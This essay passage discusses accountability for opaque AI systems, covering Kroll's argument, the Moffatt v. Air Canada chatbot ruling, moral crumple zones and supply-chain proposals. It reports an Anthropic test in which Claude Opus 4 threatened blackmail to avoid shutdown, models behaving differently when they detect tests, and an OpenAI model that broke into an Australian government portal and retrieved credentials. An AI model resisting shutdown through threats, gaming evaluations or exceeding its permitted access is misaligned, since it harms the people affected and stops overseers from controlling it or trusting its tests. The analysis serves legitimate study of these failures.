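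Kroll concludes that inscrutability is a choice, even when it results from complexity. Aircraft control systems are extremely complex, yet their makers still guarantee certain behaviour. A lender might train a model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers, because good clothes go with high incomes. The correlation may be strong, but clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a lender that examined the model properly would reject it. Kroll calls it "malpractice" for the lender to use the model anyway and then plead that it is inscrutable. He also objects to treating a program's bad outcomes as unforeseeable side effects, like pollution, because this excuses the failure in advance.

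He answers the argument from foresight with an example from medicine. Doctors often cannot foresee the result of a treatment, but they must still meet a standard of care and face punishment when they fall short.

The history of drugs, which Kroll does not discuss, supports him more directly. Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it relieves pain only in 1971. Doctors could prescribe it responsibly in the meantime because they knew what it did to patients. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, shows that people can also assign blame without knowing the mechanism. Its makers withdrew it in 1961, and its British distributor agreed to a large compensation settlement for affected families in 1973, but researchers did not identify the protein through which the drug does its damage until 2010.

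Kroll's argument has limits when applied to language models. He writes about software built for a specific purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. Its provider cannot judge whether it is fit to answer questions about flood cover, because the provider may not know that anyone uses it for that. The insurer knows the purpose but knows less about the model. No one can yet give a language model the kind of guarantee that engineers give for an aircraft. Kroll could reply that a company that needs such a guarantee should not have bought a language model, and this reply is sound as a point about accountability.

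Kroll's claim that no system is wholly inscrutable is also narrower than it sounds. Knowing why a bank bought a model does not explain why the model rejected a particular applicant. And a charge of malpractice requires an agreed standard of good practice, yet he described the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour as almost entirely unexplored.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small Canadian case shows how little a forum may need to know about a chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution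 Tribunal, which hears small claims.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument a "remarkable submission". In February 2024, it ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not explain why a customer should trust one page of its site more than another. The airline had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

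Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal decided the case without knowing whether a language model was involved, let alone how it worked. The tribunal needed only the airline's policy, the fact that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot, and the text of the chatbot's answer, which he had kept in a screenshot.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because the answer contradicted a written policy. If a chatbot gave poor advice on a question with no settled answer, a court would have to decide what reasonable care required. It would look at testing, warnings and supervision, as it would with a human adviser.

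### How blame goes missing

If the excuse is so weak, something else must explain why it succeeds. In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems. She and her co-authors updated them for machine learning in the 2022 paper. The last column applies them to the insurer.

| Barrier | What happens | What machine learning adds | What the insurer might say |
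|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that nobody can tell who was at fault | Separate teams choose the data, train, test and monitor, often starting from another company's model | "The model came from our provider" |
| "Bugs" | People accept errors as a natural hazard of software | Wrong answers seem an unavoidable part of any statistical system | "All chatbots make mistakes" |
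| The computer as scapegoat | People blame a machine, which cannot bear moral blame | Developers call systems intelligent, or point to chance or a known error rate | "The AI got it wrong" |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim the rights to software but disclaim responsibility for harm | Trade secrets keep auditors out, and companies blame the user | "Our terms tell customers to check" |

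Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to how companies produce and sell software, and to the mystique around it. They consider tracing a harm through several companies' components a solvable technical problem. None of the barriers depends on ignorance of the model's internal steps.

One of their examples shows how an error rate can serve as an excuse. A system that detects skin cancer is right in 94 percent of cases, in tests and in use. If a clinic examines 10,000 patients, the system will misdiagnose about 600 of them, and its developers can say each time that it performed as promised. But people decided that 94 percent was good enough and whether a doctor would look again at doubtful cases. They can answer for those decisions even if no one can explain any of the errors.

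Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe a likely case. One therapist supervises several chatbots that give advice in parallel, and takes over when a chatbot's output matches a list of warning signs. The therapist cannot follow all the conversations but is responsible when one goes wrong.

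Even when a person is in charge of an AI system, a forum deciding who should answer for it has to ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to intervene. If not, the company that designed the arrangement should answer for it.

The way people talk about AI makes such excuses easier to accept. Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford coined the term "enchanted determinism" for descriptions of deep learning as both magical and highly accurate. Someone who describes a system this way can cite its accuracy as a reason to use it on people and its mystery as a reason not to expect an explanation when it fails.

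### "It is only statistics"

Writers who challenge the black-box image of AI sometimes overcorrect. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) discusses a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at an invented company. Emails in the prompt revealed that an engineer planned to shut the model down and implied that he was having an affair. In 84 percent of the resulting texts, the model threatened to blackmail him. Salvaggio writes that "the black box is about statistics, not ethics," and argues that the model followed statistical patterns shaped by the prompt, as it would if someone had asked for a story.

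He is right that a threatening email is not evidence of moral deliberation. But "it followed statistical patterns" does not explain the threat, because it fits every possible result. It would apply equally to the 16 percent of texts without a threat, and it would still apply if only 3 percent had contained one. It correctly describes the last step, in which the software draws a token according to its probability, but not the computation that produced the probabilities.

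Mechanistic explanations are better because a test can show them to be wrong. In the Dallas experiment, replacing Texas with California could have left the answer unchanged. Nobody could have predicted "Sacramento" just from knowing that the model is statistical. Salvaggio also writes that whatever is most frequent in the training data is most frequent in the output. This is plausible as a rough tendency, but it would not lead anyone to expect the two parallel paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59.

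Another difficulty with his position is that he accepts that the connections inside a model are still incomprehensible, yet is certain that they contain nothing like moral reasoning. Researchers would have to study those connections by experiment to find out whether a model represents the harm to the engineer and whether this representation affects what it writes. People who say that the model "decided" to blackmail the engineer also assert a mechanism that the output alone cannot establish.

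Salvaggio's argument about accountability does not depend on this claim. He distinguishes interpretability, which concerns the network's internal connections, from transparency about companies' choices. Companies chose the training data and the standards for judging it, wrote the system prompt, and decided how to alter users' text before or after the model processes it. His example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which owed its distinctive character largely to a hidden instruction someone had written, telling it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. When a company keeps such choices from the public, it is making a policy decision that it can reverse.

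### What opacity costs

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for the other side in 2004. He argued that we hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they control it. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers could not have predicted, even in principle. Blaming them would be unjust, and nobody else had control either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

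Considering the decision to use the machine closes part of the accountability gap. A company that cannot predict its system's behaviour still controls whether to release it, and can limit what it is able to do. But if the company took every reasonable precaution and the system still harmed someone in a way nobody could have anticipated, there may be no one to blame, just as a patient can die after an operation in which no one made a mistake.

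The victim need not bear the cost in such a case. Cooper and colleagues point to strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves fault. They would place this liability on the company best able to prevent the harm, which also gives it a motive to take great care. But strict liability does not show anyone how to avoid the next accident, which is where not understanding the mechanism does the most damage.

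Strandburg argues that when an institution makes rules with an inscrutable model, nobody can read the rule and notice a case that it will get wrong, which people are fairly good at doing with rules in plain language. The institution can still explain a lot, including which part of a decision it has automated, which facts the model takes into account, what the model is supposed to predict, and how officials should combine its output with other information. It can also publish where the training data came from and how well the model did in tests.

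Her main example is a model that assessed the risk of patients with pneumonia and did very well in validation tests. The researchers also built a less accurate but readable model from the same data, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, although they are in great danger. Hospitals had routinely sent these patients to intensive care, so most of them had recovered, and the model had learned only that they recovered. A hospital that relied on its rating might have sent them home. The original, opaque model had presumably learned the same thing. It might also have learned other dangerous patterns that did not show up in the readable one, but the researchers had no way to check.

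The hospital could have answered for its decision to use the model after a patient died, but it would have been better for the patient if someone had found the fault beforehand. *Escaping AI’s Magic Black Box* (American Scientist, 2025) raises the worry that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand. This is too strong as a general rule, since a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, filter its answers or retrain it. But the company may not know whether it has removed the fault or only the symptom.

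Testing can make up for a lack of understanding only if a system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Aspirin has the same effect whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model may behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested. Researchers have found one model that was developing a hidden goal of satisfying its evaluator.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1 percent of all other conversations. In 10,000 tests, it will fail to recognise about 100 and misbehave in about one of those 100. The company will estimate a failure rate of about 0.01 percent and expect about 100 failures in a million real conversations, but there will be about 10,000. More tests of the same kind would make the company more confident in the wrong estimate.

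Percy and d'Avila Garcez cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests but behave unpredictably in the real world. This gap can have simpler causes than a model recognising tests, such as customers asking questions the testers never thought of. Monitoring in real use would expose either kind of failure, but only after it has affected someone.

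Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for understanding AI models in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes, he calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The history of medicine suggests that this is an exaggeration. Amodei makes a stronger, practical point that inspecting a model's internals could reveal problems that tests of its behaviour miss. He wanted interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

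These arguments establish that opacity makes some harms harder to prevent, but they do not help the insurer. A company that knows no one can inspect a model well enough to rule out a certain failure must weigh that before using the model, and it can be asked to justify its decision to use it.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The website holds statistics, not patients' records. According to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

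Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament after a senator requested them.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The model gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of earlier runs |
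| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
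| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testifies before a parliamentary committee |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The first delay was partly a monitoring problem. OpenAI found the break-in only because the July attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review old runs. The second delay had nothing to do with how well anyone understood the model's internals, because OpenAI knew by 12 August whose portal its model had entered.

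Kwon said at the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is similar to the insurer's excuse but milder, since it treats an incomplete explanation as a reason to say nothing yet. Kwon no longer defended this reasoning, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

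The record supports him, because waiting had not produced an accurate account. On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency by email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. Officials repeated this assurance in a briefing for their minister, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early warning that stated what was still unknown would have served the officials better. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own.

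He said the delay also happened because staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and so had written to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The agency also erred by not noticing the email for almost 36 hours and by first rating the incident as low in impact.

The hearing only partly met Bovens's definition of accountability. A senior representative explained the company's conduct, the members questioned him, and the chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had declined to appear. At the time of the hearing, the government was still examining whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was only considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. If the company escapes sanction, the reason is more likely to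 be gaps in the law than the opacity of its model.

Opacity matters more for what OpenAI can promise. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) summarises the company's account of the break-in. The model had difficulty obtaining the figures, examined technical information and source code, and then took steps that gave it access to non-public material. This account describes the model's actions but does not explain why it continued when it met a barrier.

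Without that explanation, OpenAI has mainly put controls around the model. It has restricted network access, and Kwon told the committee that an alarm now sounds if a model misuses the internet during tests. He said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. That is far better than 29 days, but it also means that models were still gaining unauthorized access to systems.

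In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to take accountability partly by helping to develop practical approaches to disclosing and responding to such incidents. That may well be useful, but by Bovens's definition a company cannot hold itself accountable, because someone else has to be able to impose consequences.

### Percy and Garcez on supply chains, outcomes and users

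Percy and d'Avila Garcez consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to explain an entire large language model, so they look for forms of accountability that do not depend on such an explanation. They propose three changes to a 2021 scheme, which centred on the team or company that built an application. With language models, the most serious risks may lie in a model that the builder rents and does not control.

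In an AI supply chain, the company that trains the model, the one that builds an application on it and the user would each answer for their own contribution. The model provider would supply documentation, test results and guarantees that its customers would rely on in their contracts. Independent auditors and benchmark designers would check the provider's claims, much as auditors check company accounts. The insurer could then hold its provider to a promise about accuracy but would remain responsible for the brochure.

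This division makes sense between companies, but it could make things worse for people outside the chain. A customer who has to work out which of four companies was at fault faces the problem of many hands again. Moffatt only had to claim against the airline, which could separately pursue any complaint it had against a supplier. A supply-chain scheme should likewise have one company answer to the person harmed and recover its losses from the others.

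Because tests before release miss too much, Percy and d'Avila Garcez want continuous monitoring of what systems do in use. The information would come from logs, users, civil society groups and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and the response would depend on the severity of the risk. In the Medicare case, such monitoring might have shortened the 54 days before discovery, but shortening the 29 days before notification would have required a duty to tell someone.

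Users can jailbreak a model or use it for scams, so the paper argues that they should share responsibility, through warnings, access controls, enforceable rules and sometimes legal penalties. It also argues that this should not shift blame away from developers, and it criticises terms of service that hardly anyone reads. There is still a considerable risk that users will become a new crumple zone. Someone who deliberately gets a model to write a phishing email should answer for it, but a customer who believes what an airline's chatbot says about fares has done nothing wrong, whatever the terms say.

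They illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical security agency that buys a system to detect threats in public messages. Over time, the agency starts using it to monitor the general population, and analysts find prompts that make it infer people's political views. Auditors at any one company would see only part of this under the older approach. Under the new one, the platform might notice the unusual usage pattern, the model provider would already have documented the model's limits in inferring sensitive facts, and the company that assembled the system could report that the agency had departed from its purpose.

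The example is hypothetical and assumes that each company would report on a paying customer. The paper concedes that its measures require credible tests, shared information and suitable incentives, and that without them dominant companies could capture the scheme or make it merely symbolic. It also accepts that threats to fundamental rights or national security may require formal regulation.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez think that sufficiently autonomous AI agents will themselves have to be held accountable, much as other users are, possibly with some practical form of legal personhood. This is the wrong approach. An agent could perhaps explain its conduct on request, but it has no money to pay Moffatt's refund, and it is unclear what would count as a sanction for it. Air Canada could not persuade the tribunal that its chatbot was a separate entity. An agent with legal personhood would be one,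 so the next airline could avoid liability unless the law kept the company liable as well.
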